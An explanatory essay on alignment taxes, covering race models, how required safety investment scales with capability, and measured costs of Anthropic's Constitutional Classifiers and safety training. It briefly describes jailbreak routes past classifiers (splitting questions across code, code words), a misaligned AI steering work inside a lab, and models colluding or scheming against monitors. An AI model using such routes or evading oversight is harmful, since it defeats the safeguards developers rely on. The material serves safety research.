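# Alignment taxes that fall with safety research, and what they do to AI races

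## What an alignment tax is and what makes it fall

An alignment tax, or safety tax, is whatever extra a developer must spend or give up to build an AI system that is aligned rather than a similar one that is not. An aligned system is, roughly, one that reliably does what people want of it. In their entry on the term for the Alignment Forum, a discussion site for researchers, markovial and Dakara count money, developer time, extra computing power to train and run the model, and lost performance. They expect the real tax to lie between two extremes. If the tax is zero, an aligned system performs as well as an unaligned one, so nobody has a reason to deploy the unaligned one. If the tax is total, aligning a system destroys all of its performance, so a developer must either deploy an unaligned system or go without one.

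*The case for a negative alignment tax*, an online essay, argues that a significant tax looks increasingly unlikely and that aligned systems may perform better than unaligned ones. If that is right, much of the worry about racing goes away. The rest of the work on this subject assumes that making AI systems safe does carry a tax.

An alignment tax has a one-off part and a recurring part. Somebody has to do the research once to find a method that makes a system safe. After that, every developer who uses the method needs staff to apply it and compute to run it on each system, and the system may lose some usefulness. Suppose a method costs $12 million to discover and adds 5 percent to the computing bill of every model. The research costs $12 million per model if a lab uses the method on only one, but $3 million per model if it uses it on four. The extra 5 percent still applies to each model.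 So the tax per model can fall because the research doesn't have to be repeated, and it can fall again if somebody finds a way to get the same protection for 2 percent.

### Paying the tax and reducing it

EA Forum's *alignment tax*, a reference entry that draws on a 2020 talk by alignment researcher Paul Christiano, says he distinguishes two ways of dealing with the tax. One is to get developers to accept it, by persuading them individually or by helping them coordinate so that they all accept it together. The other is to reduce it, either by putting more effort into existing algorithms that are easy to align, so that they outperform the rest, or by making the leading algorithms easier to align.

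Both approaches aim to bring the tax within what developers will accept. markovial and Dakara describe the aim of reduction as a tax low enough that developers would willingly accept it. Suppose a lab would give up 10 percent of its model's performance for safety, but making the model safe reduces performance by 30 percent. A law or an agreement with rivals might bring the lab to accept the 30 percent loss, or research might lower the tax to 10 percent. A combination also works if the lab ends up willing to accept the remaining tax. A race tends to widen the gap between the tax and what a lab will accept, because a lab with a rival close behind can give up less performance.

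### Race models with a fixed trade-off

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) introduced a model that much later work builds on. Several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has some capability c and chooses a level of safety s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Its score, which represents its speed, is c − s, so any added safety slows the team by the same amount. The team with the highest score wins, and its system works safely with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.

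Enmity, e, measures how much a team minds losing. A team with e = 0 does not care who wins, while a team with e = 1 considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster. Each team's capability is a random draw between 0 and a ceiling, μ. When μ is high, differences in capability are large compared with what a team could gain by skimping on safety.

Armstrong and colleagues then look for the Nash equilibrium, a set of choices from which no team can do better by changing its own choice alone. In the simplest case no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. Let one of n teams cut its safety by a small amount ε. Its chance of winning rises by ε/μ, and winning instead of losing is worth s × e to it, so it gains εse/μ. Against that, it would have won anyway with probability 1/n, and those wins are now more dangerous by ε, so it loses ε/n. The team stops cutting where gain and loss are equal,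 and that gives

s = μ/(en),

or full safety if μ is at least en. With two teams, maximal enmity and μ = 1, each team chooses s = 0.5 and the chance of disaster is 50 percent. With five teams it is 80 percent.

Christiano's two approaches both fit this formula. A scheme for getting developers to accept the alignment tax lowers e. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (Bova, Müller and Harack, 2021) adds a pledge under which the winner gives a share of its profits to good causes. The losers care about those causes too, so losing is less bad for them and effective enmity falls. If the pledge covers half the prize and firms regard the donation as 40 percent as bad as a disaster, enmity falls to 0.625 of its former value, and the two teams above move from s = 0.5 to s = 0.8. The alignment tax is unchanged, but the teams are more willing to accept it.

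Lowering the tax has the same effect as raising μ. If research halves the cost of safety, the score becomes c − s/2. Doubling every score leaves the ranking unchanged, so this is the original race with μ twice as large. The chance of disaster falls from 50 percent to zero with two teams, but only from 80 percent to 60 percent with five. These figures depend on a scale that Armstrong and colleagues chose for convenience, so they shouldn't be read as estimates. They do show that a falling tax could matter a great deal, at least where competing teams don't cancel the gain by taking more risk because the activity has become safer, which economists call risk compensation.

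But nothing inside the model can make the tax fall. Armstrong and colleagues write that there is little anyone can do about μ, since the technology largely determines it, and suggest steering research towards approaches in which risk-taking brings little advantage. Bova and colleagues call the game static. Every team chooses once and the race ends when someone wins, which leaves no time beforehand for research to lower the tax or afterwards for anyone to benefit. In a footnote, Armstrong and colleagues mention a dynamic process as a possible refinement.

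Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager (2023), in *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI*, loosened one of these assumptions. Earlier models, they point out, treat capability as something nature hands to each team, whereas real developers buy it. In their version each developer buys compute and splits it between performance and safety:

p = B × Xₚ^β  and  s = A × Xₛ^α × p^(−θ).

Here Xₚ and Xₛ are the compute used for performance p and safety s. In this model, s is the odds of avoiding a disaster, so it can exceed 1. The exponents α and β give the returns to each use of compute. A is the productivity of safety work, and θ measures how much harder safety becomes as performance rises, so a large θ means a large safety tax. θ can also be zero or negative in markets where only safe products sell. Jensen and colleagues give self-driving cars as a likely example.

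Under this formula, if a developer multiplies both kinds of spending by the same factor, safety changes by that factor raised to the power α − θβ. With α and β both at 0.5, safety improves if θ is below 1 and gets worse if θ is above 1. In the second case, a growing lab could double its safety budget, keep the same split, and end up with a more dangerous system. Some researchers use the term "safety tax functions" to describe how the required safety effort grows with capability.

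### When past research moves the tax

In Jensen and colleagues' model, A and θ are still constants, so a developer who spends heavily on safety gets a safer system now but no advantage later. The natural next step is to let A depend on past safety research. The tax is then endogenous, meaning that choices made inside the model determine its size.

Each year's safety research is a flow that adds to the safety knowledge stock, which consists of the methods, tests and results that go on protecting later systems. If research adds 10 units a year and none of it goes out of date, the stock is 40 after four years and stays there even if all spending stops. If a tenth of the old stock becomes useless each year, because new systems work differently from the ones it was made for, the stock is about 34 after four years and shrinks as soon as spending stops.

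In the static race, a team that skimps on safety endangers only the system it is building. When safety research accumulates as a stock, a team that cuts this research to win this year also leaves itself, and perhaps everyone else, a higher tax next year. Research that doesn't seem worth doing for one system may be worth doing for five. Timing also matters, because a result that arrives a year too late for one system may still help with the next.

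Armstrong and colleagues need only one probability of catastrophe, because their race ends when one winner builds one system. A race that runs for years instead calls for a hazard rate, which is the chance per unit of time that a catastrophe happens, given that none has happened yet. At a hazard rate of 0.01 a month, the chance of getting through a year without a catastrophe is 0.99 to the power of 12, or about 0.89. The chance of a catastrophe is therefore about 11 percent within one year and about 21 percent within two. If safety research halves the hazard rate after six months, the risk during those six months is unchanged, and the first year's figure drops to just under 9 percent.

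The EA Forum's *State vs. step risk* describes a distinction that seems to originate in Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014). A state risk comes from being in a certain situation, and it grows with the time spent there. For example, a large asteroid is more likely to strike by 2030 than by 2029. A step risk comes from moving into a new situation, and its size generally doesn't depend on how long the move takes. For AI, the corresponding terms are state hazard, which accrues for as long as a system of a given capability exists, and step hazard, which accrues with each advance to a more capable system.

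EA Forum describes AI as perhaps the clearest case of a step risk. That fits if there is one great transition. If there is instead a long series of models, each on the market for a year or two, both kinds of risk are probably present. Criminals can misuse an existing model at any time, and a new one may behave in ways that no earlier model did.

The difference matters for delay. Suppose that the next advance carries a 10 percent risk and that a year of research would halve it. If waiting exposes the world to a hazard of 0.1 percent a month, the total risk with the delay is about 6 percent, and waiting is worth it. If the hazard is 1 percent a month, the total is about 16 percent, and going ahead immediately is safer. According to *Superintelligence 27*, notes from a reading group on Bostrom's book, he judged the state risks of the world before advanced AI to be low relative to the step risk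 of AI. That is a large part of why he thought fast progress in computer hardware was undesirable.

### Differential technological development

The policy idea behind a falling alignment tax is older than the term. In *Existential Risks* (2002), Bostrom argued that if a technology is feasible and has large commercial potential, it is probably impossible to stop everyone from developing it. An imperfect ban is good enough for some technologies, but for others, such as self-replicating machines that can survive in the wild, a single breach could end humanity. People can still influence how quickly different technologies arrive and, to some extent, in what order.

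He gave the name differential technological development to the policy of slowing dangerous technologies and speeding up beneficial ones, especially those that reduce the hazards of other technologies. His examples were putting defences against nanotechnology in place before the weapons spread, and developing vaccines and sensors before new biological agents appear. In *Superintelligence* he restated the policy as a general principle, emphasising technologies that raise or lower existential risk, the risk of human extinction or of some comparably permanent loss. Safety research that lowers the alignment tax is a fairly direct application. Its supporters do not need to stop anyone from building AI as long as the means of making it safe arrive first, with a tax low enough for developers to accept.

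Nielsen (2024), in *Notes on Differential Technological Development*, raised two objections. He thought Bostrom dismissed bans too quickly, since people fit locks even though a lock will not stop a determined burglar. His larger objection was that it is often hard to tell which technologies are protective. A missile shield looks defensive, but a country that has one may feel freer to strike first. Bostrom's 2002 paper listed superintelligence among the technologies worth promoting, because it would help against other dangers, and Nielsen suspected that few people would now agree. This second objection has some force for AI safety, since a technique that makes a model easier to control may also make it more useful, and so speed up the race.

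Bostrom's policy also depends on a difference in speed. He calls developments that advance offence and defence equally "neutral" from a security perspective. Safety research can likewise make steady progress without changing the balance.

### A falling tax and a moving frontier

Suppose a new model's alignment tax is 30 percent of its performance, and research halves the tax on any given model each year. Suppose also that a more capable generation appears every year, and its tax starts at 30 percent again because the old methods do not fully carry over.

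| Year | First generation | Second generation | Third generation | Tax on the newest model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 30% | – | – | 30% |
| 1 | 15% | 30% | – | 30% |
| 2 | 7.5% | 15% | 30% | 30% |

The columns for single generations show the fixed-capability tax, which is the tax on making a system of a given capability level safe. It falls every year, and a researcher who measured it could correctly report that it had fallen by three quarters in two years. The last column shows the frontier tax, which is the tax on the most capable system at the time, and it stays constant. A lab that always builds at the capability frontier faces a 30 percent tax every year, however good the research is. The tax is 15 percent for a lab one generation behind and 7.5 percent for a lab two generations behind.

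Jensen and colleagues' formula gives the same pattern if A, the productivity of safety work, can grow. With α at 0.5 and θ at 1, a rise of about 41 percent in A halves the compute needed for a given level of safety. A rise of about 41 percent in performance then doubles that compute, returning it to its original level.

The figures in the table are invented, and the outcome depends on them. If generations came every two years, the leading lab's tax would be 30 percent in the first year of each and 15 percent in the second. If the old methods carried over well enough for each generation's tax to start a fifth lower than the last, the frontier tax would fall from 30 percent to 24 and then 19. If each new generation were a fifth harder to make safe, the frontier tax would rise from 30 percent to 36 and then 43, even as the tax on every existing model kept halving.

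Developers at or near the frontier have the strongest reason to skimp on safety, and in the table the research helps them least. They could get the lower tax by waiting a year, but in a race that may mean losing. So evidence that the tax is falling for models of a given capability leaves open whether the lower tax ever reaches the developers who are racing.

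## How the required safety investment changes as capability grows

The example of yearly model generations assumed that each generation starts with a tax of 30 percent. How much safety work a more capable system needs is an open question, and people tend to picture the answer in one of two ways. Some talk about finding a solution to the alignment problem, after which safety work can stop. Others talk about a safety tax, as if a constant share of resources had to go into safety forever. *Safety tax functions* (Cotton-Barratt, 2024) treats both pictures as special cases of one curve.

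The curve gives the safety level S that a dangerous technology needs at each capability level C. Cotton-Barratt suggests measuring both by total inputs since the technology began, such as dollars or researcher-months. Using the same unit for both makes the ratio of S to C meaningful. If a field has put $10 billion into capability and its systems need $1 billion of safety work, the safety tax is 10 percent.

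The safety investment, S, differs slightly from the alignment tax on a single model because it includes research as well as the work of applying it. If a discovery makes the next model easier to align, the investment in that discovery already counts towards S. Cotton-Barratt concedes that combining the two is messy, because the total then depends on how much of each people do.

### Problems with a solution and problems without one

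Some technical problems need to be solved only once. After that, applying the solution costs very little compared with the technology as a whole. Fire-resistant materials work this way, even in buildings much larger than their inventors had in mind. On the graph, S rises until the solution is found and then stays flat. For an ongoing problem, S keeps rising. Computer security is the standard example, since every advance in the underlying systems gives attackers new ways in.

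Most real problems require both a one-time effort and a continuing one. Error-correcting codes solve the problem of noisy signals but permanently reduce efficiency a little, and individual security holes can often be fixed completely even though new ones keep appearing. Suppose a problem takes 50 units of work to solve and then needs safety spending equal to 2 percent of capability spending. The tax is 52 percent when capability is at 100 units, 7 percent at 1,000, and 2.5 percent at 10,000.

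Cotton-Barratt lists four things that affect whether developers can coordinate to pay enough, in rough order of importance: how high the tax peaks, how suddenly it gets there, how long it stays there, and where it settles in the long run. A tax that never exceeds 0.1 percent should be fairly easy to pay. If safety ever needs a thousand times as much investment as capability, the world will need very serious coordination. People may accept a high tax more readily if it is a one-off. The long-run level matters because competition can weaken any agreement over time.

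The more suddenly the required tax rises as capability grows, the larger the share of new work that must go to safety. Suppose a field has put 100 units into capability and 10 into safety, and the required tax rises from 10 percent to 100 percent. If capability grows from 100 to 1,000 during that rise, safety must grow from 10 to 1,000, which takes about half of all new work. If capability grows only from 100 to 120, safety must grow from 10 to 120, which takes 110 of the next 130 units, or about 85 percent.

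Cotton-Barratt expects the required safety investment for a typical technology to peak at intermediate capability. A technology too weak to hurt anyone needs hardly any safety work. Once it is mature, researchers have nothing important left to learn about making it more powerful or safer, so only the steady cost of applying the best methods remains. In between, developers also have to fund safety research. The required investment can peak several times, or never rise above its long-run level if researchers happen to finish the safety research early.

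The analysis so far has treated a system as either safe or unsafe. In practice, more investment lowers the risk, so Cotton-Barratt replaces the single curve with contours, like the height lines on a map, each showing the tax that keeps risk below a certain level. Suppose a 10 percent tax holds the risk to 1 in 100. If engineers understand the hazard and extra safety is mostly a matter of backup systems, 12 percent might hold it to 1 in 1,000, and the contours lie close together. If nobody knows how hard the problem is, developers who want to be nearly certain of safety must invest enough for the case where it is very hard, and the 1-in-1,000 contour might lie at 300 percent. Cotton-Barratt suspects that AI is like the second case. Anyone who expects the world to accept a 10 percent tax can also use the contours to find the risk it will be running.

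### How fast safety has to grow

Cotton-Barratt draws his curves without equations. A simple one that covers the main cases is a power law,

S* = a × C^η,

where S* is the required safety level, a sets the scale, and η (the Greek letter eta) measures how steeply the requirement climbs. Dividing by C gives the tax, a × C^(η − 1).

| η | Required safety when capability rises 100-fold | Safety tax |
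|---|---|---|
| 0 | Unchanged | Falls 100-fold |
| 0.5 | Rises 10-fold | Falls 10-fold |
| 1 | Rises 100-fold | Unchanged |
| 1.5 | Rises 1,000-fold | Rises 10-fold |

A once-and-done problem has an η of 0 after its solution, and a constant safety tax means an η of 1.

Systems stay safe as long as S is at least S*. Taking logarithms gives ln S* = ln a + η ln C, so if capability grows at a rate g, the requirement grows at η × g. A field that is only just safe today therefore has to grow its safety level at least η times as fast as its capability. If capability doubles every year and η is 1.5, safety has to grow 2.8-fold a year. If safety only doubles each year, the field has 71 percent of the safety it needs after one year and 25 percent after four, even if it never cuts the share of its effort that goes to safety. A field that started with four times the safety it needed would stay safe for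 those four years and then fall short.

The equation also gives the safety range, (S/a)^(1/η), which is the highest capability that developers currently know how to make safe. Doubling S quadruples the range when η is 0.5, but increases it by only 59 percent when η is 1.5.

The compute model of Jensen and colleagues also has an η, equal to θβ/α. To keep the same odds of avoiding disaster, a developer must increase its safety compute in proportion to its performance compute raised to the power η.

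*Toward Alignment Scaling Laws* (Canale, 2026), a single-author preprint, applies the same kind of equation to a measurable quantity, the effort needed to reduce some failure to a fixed rate in a model of a given size. Each risk has its own exponent. The estimates so far, for open models of up to 72 billion parameters, range from about −0.05 to 0.89, and the highest is too uncertain to distinguish from 1. Canale makes no claim about frontier models.

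The preprint's mathematics matters more here than its estimates. If a developer must deal with several risks and each follows its own power law, the one with the largest exponent eventually dominates, however small it looks at first. Suppose one risk needs 0.1 × C^0.5 units of safety work and another needs 0.0001 × C^1.5. At C = 1, the total tax (safety work as a share of C) is 10 percent, nearly all of it for the first risk. The tax falls to 1.1 percent at C = 100 and reaches its minimum of about 0.6 percent at C = 1,000. By C = 1,000,000 it is back at 10 percent, now nearly all for the second risk. A researcher who fitted a single power law to the figures for C = 1 and C = 100 would find an exponent of 0.52 and underestimate the safety work needed at C = 1,000,000 by a factor of about 750. Canale proves that fits on small models always underestimate the safety work needed for larger ones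 when the exponents differ and nothing else changes.

By the same result, a sum of fixed power laws can only get steeper as capability grows, so the tax can fall and then rise but can't rise and then fall. Cotton-Barratt's hump can appear only if η starts above 1 and later drops below it, which means researchers must find better methods along the way. This is possible because the exponent depends on the method as much as on the risk, but the expected decline then requires discoveries that may not happen.

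### The case for a peak at moderate superintelligence

In *AI safety tax dynamics*, Cotton-Barratt (2024) considers only existential risk. He thinks the required tax probably peaks when AI is mildly to moderately superintelligent, that is, some way beyond human level at research and strategic planning.

Before that point, he argues, a misaligned system has few ways to endanger everyone. It would struggle to build a power base. It might work through a crime syndicate, but it isn't clear that the syndicate would outcompete existing criminals who also use AI. It also couldn't easily set up a leading AI lab in secret, because that takes so much compute and organisation. It could live as a parasite inside a real lab and steer the work there, but the lab has the hard power and can watch for this, so the system would need an overwhelming advantage in information. If something did go wrong, the damage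 would be less likely to be an existential catastrophe than with a stronger system.

He expects a low tax at the high end of capability because there is surely some way to build a mind that does a lot of useful, safe thinking. The first such minds may need heavy oversight. With more research, developers should get better at telling safe thinking from unsafe thinking and at understanding what prompts the latter, until they can build minds that need little checking. By the time strong superintelligence is close, moderately superintelligent systems, or people before them, will probably have worked out most of the general theory. Developers will also have had plenty of practice, because those earlier systems will have been dangerous enough to require it. If a high tax were still necessary, he expects that clearer common knowledge of the dangers would make it easier to agree on.

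In the middle period, systems are powerful but the theory is unfinished. AI is also most likely to speed up capability research far more than safety research during this period, which would push the tax even higher. Cotton-Barratt would like people to prepare now by laying the political groundwork for a high alignment tax and by speeding up uses of AI that could help, including with coordination. He doesn't want this to displace safety work on early human-level systems, since nobody can do that work later. He says he isn't very confident in any of this.

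The early part of the argument depends heavily on counting only existential risk. If the aim is to prevent any serious harm, the tax starts to climb earlier than it does on Cotton-Barratt's curve. Transformer's *Yoshua Bengio*, an article from early 2026, reports the AI researcher's concern about cyber attacks. His example is the use of Anthropic's programming tool Claude Code in attacks in late 2025, allegedly by a group with Chinese state backing. Bengio said that models had become more useful to hackers far faster than defenders had learned to detect and block them.

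In the discussion under the post, one reader objected to the late part. Cotton-Barratt had also suggested that strong superintelligence would probably be philosophically competent in some sense, and so able to recognise which directions are safe. The reader put the chance of that at only 30 or 40 percent unless developers try hard for it, even if the system is trying to do what people want. Cotton-Barratt replied that he meant something weaker, namely skill at complex questions that have factual answers but can't be settled by testing. He thinks whether a system will stay aligned is one such question. If developers can keep systems aligned until they have this skill, he expects fewer failures afterwards. That may be right, but it assumes that developers get through the dangerous stretch first.

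### Steeper rises and taxes that never fall

Evan Hubinger, who leads an alignment team at Anthropic, agrees that the tax has been low so far and considers most current models pretty well aligned. In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* (2025), he uses a scale of difficulty by his colleague Chris Olah, which runs from trivial through the steam engine and the Apollo programme to P versus NP, an unsolved problem in mathematics. If developers only have to train away faults they can easily detect, alignment is about as hard as building the steam engine. Hubinger thinks it could well turn out to be as hard as the Apollo programme, because the reasons to expect difficulty have barely applied so far.

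People can still read what a model did and judge whether it was acceptable, but they will lose that check when a system is smarter than its overseers. They will then also lose the ability to find a fault, fix it and try again. The misaligned behaviour that researchers have found so far has also been easy to spot, because the models wrote out their bad reasoning. Hubinger worries most about training on long real-world tasks, such as running a company, which rewards gathering resources and influence. In early 2024 he gave this a 20 to 25 percent chance of being catastrophic, and in late 2025 he thought developers had hardly begun such training. This is consistent with the tax peaking at moderate superintelligence, but it suggests that the tax would rise suddenly, at about the point where oversight stops working. Today's low tax is therefore poor evidence of how high the peak will be.

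*The state of AI safety in four fake graphs* (2026) is more hopeful about that transition. It says models are arguably already too capable for human supervision alone to keep them safe, yet alignment has kept improving because models can monitor other models. This works only as long as the models don't collude or scheme against their developers, and the post reports no very significant signs of that yet. If that remains true, the required safety investment may rise less steeply than Hubinger fears.

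Others doubt that progress on current systems counts towards the later requirement at all. *Product Alignment is not Superintelligence Alignment* separates "local" alignment, which makes today's products behave well, from "asymptotic" alignment, which would make superintelligence safe to build. If the two are that distinct, the field could build up a large S on its products and still have almost none of the S that matters at the peak.

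The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit research group, is more pessimistic still. Its research scientists say in *The Problem* that smarter-than-human AI will lead to an unprecedented catastrophe if anyone builds it this decade. If they are right, developers don't have time to make the safety investment required at the peak. Even if Cotton-Barratt is right that strong superintelligence needs only a modest tax, nobody would survive to reach that stage. His argument from practice has a similar weakness, because developers gain experience with dangerous systems only if they survive their early mistakes.

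*The Alignment Trap* (2025) gives a reason why the tax might never fall. More capable systems can do more damage, so society demands a lower chance of catastrophic failure, but checking that a complex system meets such a standard becomes computationally intractable. The stricter demand amounts to moving to a stricter risk contour as capability grows. Suppose that each tenfold cut in accepted risk doubles the safety work needed, and that accepted risk falls tenfold each time capability rises tenfold. This adds about 0.3 to the exponent η, so an η of 0.8 becomes 1.1 and the tax rises with capability instead of falling.

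The second half is less decisive because it applies to methods that depend on verifying the behaviour of a highly expressive model, while Cotton-Barratt's mature systems are supposed to be safe by construction. The main disagreement is about whether anyone can build such systems.

A more moderate position is that AI safety is an ongoing problem, like computer security. *why solving alignment is likely a category mistake* compares hoping to solve alignment to expecting one paper to settle geopolitical stability. *Six Thoughts on AI Safety* also expects that no single insight will solve the problem, and adds that even good fixes spread slowly. Researchers knew by 1996 that MD5, a widely used method for checking that data is unaltered, had weaknesses, yet many systems still used it in 2020. In aviation, where everyone has a strong interest in safety, deaths per passenger-kilometre took 50 years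 to fall roughly a hundredfold.

The essay therefore recommends always devoting a fixed and sufficiently high share of compute to safety research, monitoring and other protections, instead of making one great effort at a critical moment. In the formula, a constant share remains enough if η is at most 1 and the share starts high enough. If η is above 1, any constant share eventually becomes too small. *Four fake graphs*, a later post on the same blog, gives some reason for concern, because it finds that alignment has improved with capability, but by less than the higher stakes require.

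Nielsen (2025), in *ASI existential risk*, questions what S should include. He argues that the basic danger is the power superintelligence would give people, along with lower barriers to making dangerous technologies, whether or not any AI goes out of control. On that view, the alignment tax could fall to zero while the investment needed to protect society from people misusing well-behaved systems kept rising. Cotton-Barratt's argument for a low tax at very high capability is mostly about building safe minds, so it does little to address this concern.

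### Where a single curve breaks down

Cotton-Barratt acknowledges several complications. Capability and safety are not really single numbers, and different parts of each matter at different times. The standards a leading system has to meet may differ from the minimum everyone else needs, and the danger may depend on how far ahead the leader is.

The tax can also vary by task. *can the safety tax be highly concentrated* proposes reserving expensive, very safe agents for the fewer than 1 percent of tasks that carry catastrophic risk. If such an agent costs ten times as much as an ordinary one and handles 1 percent of the tasks, the average cost rises by 9 percent, whereas using it for everything would add 900 percent. A lab in a race might accept a 9 percent increase, but it would have to recognise the dangerous tasks reliably, which gets harder if a system hides what it is doing.

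A new way of building AI can also make earlier safety work less relevant. If the change makes half of S obsolete, the safety range shrinks by 37 percent when η is 1.5 and by 75 percent when η is 0.5. The loss is larger at the lower exponent because each unit of safety work covered more capability. Cotton-Barratt thinks some general lessons about how to align systems would probably still apply.

Finally, some safety work may be impossible until systems reach a certain capability, and some takes time. Developers then can't build up all of S beforehand, however much they invest, and have to do part of the work after the dangerous system exists. Hubinger hopes to do some of it earlier with model organisms, which are models that researchers deliberately make misaligned to study the misalignment and test fixes. In late 2025 he thought these had just become good enough to study the effects of training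 on long tasks. If capability advances in large jumps, developers may have little warning of when the remaining work will be needed, and might have to pause capability work altogether until safety catches up.

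## What safety methods have cost, and whether the cost has fallen

Developers seldom publish the cost of their safety measures, and they hardly ever publish it twice for the same kind of method. The best exception is Constitutional Classifiers, which Anthropic built to stop its Claude models from helping people make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. The classifiers are separate AI models that read a conversation and cut it off if the content looks harmful. They guard against jailbreaks, prompts that get around a model's own training to refuse.

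### Constitutional Classifiers in 2025 and 2026

Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Constitutional Classifiers*, wrote a plain-language list of permitted and forbidden content, called a constitution, and had a language model generate training examples from it. They used these examples to train one classifier to read the user's input and another to read the model's output. Anthropic invited 405 people to attack a prototype and offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak, meaning one that works on nearly all the harmful questions in a field. After an estimated 3,000-plus hours of attempts, nobody had got answers to all ten test questions in even half the detail that an unguarded model gives. But the prototype refused many more requests than later versions did.

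Sharma and colleagues then trained improved classifiers from a smaller model, Claude 3.5 Haiku. In automated tests, a model with these classifiers refused over 95 percent of jailbreak attempts, compared with 14 percent without them. The classifiers added 23.7 percent to the compute needed to run the model and 0.38 percentage points to refusals on ordinary traffic. The 3,000 hours of attacks in the human contest targeted a different version, so they don't show how much protection a 24 percent tax provides.

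Attackers later found two ways past the classifiers. They could scatter a forbidden question across computer code and ask the model to reassemble it, or have the model write in code words, such as the names of food flavourings for dangerous chemicals. In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) made both attacks harder with an exchange classifier, which reads each answer together with the question. The tax later fell, but at first it rose because the exchange classifier used 50 percent more compute than the old pair of classifiers.

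| System | Compute (last generation = 100) | Serious vulnerabilities per 1,000 attack queries | Ordinary traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Last generation | 100 | 0.0187 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 150 | 0.0089 | 0.038% |
| Two-stage cascade | 27.8 | 0.0088 | 0.036% |
| Final system | 3.5 | 0.0051 | 0.050% |

The cascade runs a small classifier on every conversation and passes only the suspicious ones, about a tenth of the total, to a larger classifier. The final system replaces the small classifier with a linear probe, a simple calculation on numbers that the guarded model already produces while writing its answer. On an open model with 27 billion parameters, a probe takes about 377,000 operations per token (a word or part of a word), while a separate classifier with 4 billion parameters takes about 8 billion, some 21,000 times as many.

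If the old system added 23.7 percent to the computing bill, the new one, at 3.5 percent of that, adds about 0.8 percent. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* gives a similar estimate of roughly 1 percent for Claude Opus 4. This tax therefore fell by a factor of more than twenty in about a year, with no visible loss of protection.

The other two improvements are less certain. Anthropic also reports that wrongful refusals fell by 87 percent, from 0.38 percent to 0.05 percent. But when Cunningham and colleagues ran their own version of the old design, it refused only 0.073 percent of traffic, and compared with that, refusals fell by about a third. The final system also refuses slightly more than the cascade did.

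In robustness tests, attackers found 13 serious vulnerabilities in 695,000 queries against the old system and one in 198,000 against the final one. At the old rate, they would find an average of 3.7 in 198,000 queries, and would find one or none about 12 percent of the time by chance. Anthropic also changed the test questions and the reward scheme between tests, and the systems guarded different Claude models. Cunningham and colleagues doubt that the difference in models matters much, since the classifier provides most of the protection.

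Not all of the saving came from safety research. An updated version of the larger classifier, with a more efficient pipeline, cost a third as much to run. If the guarded model's running cost falls to a third for the same reasons, that part of the saving leaves the alignment tax unchanged as a share of the total cost.

### Paying a high price on a small share of actions

The cascade is cheap because it applies its expensive part selectively, like the very safe agents reserved for the riskiest tasks in the earlier example. In general, if a share f of actions costs k times as much as usual, the average cost rises by

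f × (k − 1).

Making 0.1 percent of actions 100 times as expensive raises the total cost by 9.9 percent. With that extra money, a lab could run several expensive models side by side on those actions, or pay people to check each one.

In practice, a lab has to check many harmless actions too. Anthropic's probe passes 5.5 percent of traffic to the second stage, but the final system refuses only 0.05 percent, so more than a hundred conversations get the closer check for every one refused. Anthropic can afford this because its second stage is a small model. If the second stage multiplied the cost of each action it checked by 100, checking 5.5 percent of actions would raise the total cost by about 545 percent.

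Missing dangerous actions reduces safety. If the screen catches 90 percent of them, even a perfect second stage leaves a tenth of the danger in place. The added compute also depends on how much compute the dangerous actions use, rather than their number, and they may be unusually large. Suppose that the riskiest 0.1 percent of jobs are long research projects that use 2 percent of a lab's compute. Making those jobs use 100 times as much compute would add 198 percent to the lab's total.

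### What safety training does to capability

Unlike classifiers, safety training changes the model itself and may make it worse at other things. *What Is the Geometry of the Alignment Tax?* (Young, 2026) collects several measurements of this loss. Huang and colleagues (2025) found that safety alignment harmed the reasoning of large reasoning models more than their other abilities. Mou and colleagues (2025) kept the loss within 1 percent by restricting safety training to a small, low-rank update. Niu and colleagues (2026) removed the part of each update that would have disturbed general capabilities. The loss was under 1 percent on most benchmarks, but up to 2.67 percent on mathematics and coding. These figures come from separate experiments with different methods, so they don't form a trend.

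Young offers a theory of why the loss varies. A language model represents whatever it is processing as a list of d numbers, or a point in a space with d dimensions. Young assumes that safety corresponds to one direction in this space and each capability to another, and that safety training can shift the representation by at most some distance B. If α is the angle between the safety direction and a capability direction, the tax rate is

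τ = cos²α,

and the largest safety gain that leaves the capability unchanged is B√(1 − τ). When the directions are at right angles, τ is 0 and the developer can use the whole shift for safety. At 60 degrees, τ is 0.25, and the developer still gets 87 percent of the full gain without any loss of capability. With several capabilities, τ is the squared length of the safety direction's projection onto the space that they span.

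Because τ is a square, it measures how tightly safety and capability are linked but not whether improving one helps or hurts the other. Young describes a τ of 1 as the case where any safety gain requires a loss of capability. By the paper's formula, though, safety and capability rise together if their directions coincide, and capability falls only if they point in opposite directions. Young also allows for a negative tax, in which improving a capability improves safety.

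The theory also predicts what happens as models grow. It splits the tax into two parts:

τ = τ₀ + R(d).

The first part, τ₀, cannot be reduced because it comes from overlaps in the data, where a dangerous ability and a useful one are the same ability. For example, persuading people and manipulating them both require an understanding of what they believe. The second part, R(d), exists because a model has to fit more features than it has dimensions (d), so unrelated features overlap. If m capabilities overlap with safety only by accident, and their directions are random, R(d) is about m/d.

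Suppose τ₀ is 0.02 and m is 400. The tax rate is then 0.12 for a model with 4,000 dimensions and 0.045 for one with 16,000. But if the larger model also has four times as many capabilities, its rate is still 0.12. Greater size therefore lowers the fixed-capability tax, but it may not lower the frontier tax, because the list of capabilities at the frontier keeps growing.

All of this depends on strong assumptions: that safety is roughly a single straight direction, that the training makes only small changes, that accidental overlaps behave like random ones, and that somebody picked the right safety direction. Young points out that the older findings fit many other theories equally well and doesn't count them as evidence. A real test would measure the angles before safety training and then check which abilities get worse, across models of several sizes. Young expects the loss in arithmetic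 and translation to shrink as models get larger, and the loss in chemistry and persuasive writing to level off.

The theory describes average behaviour, not deliberate attacks, for which Young thinks the tax is probably higher. It also covers only lost capability, leaving out compute and delay.

### Keeping a model's reasoning readable

Reasoning models write out a chain of thought before they answer, and developers monitor it for signs of misbehavior. According to Particle News, OpenAI's paper *Monitoring Monitorability* found that developers can make this text more informative by using a smaller model and letting it reason for longer. Doing so takes more compute and modestly reduces capability, which the researchers call a "monitorability tax."

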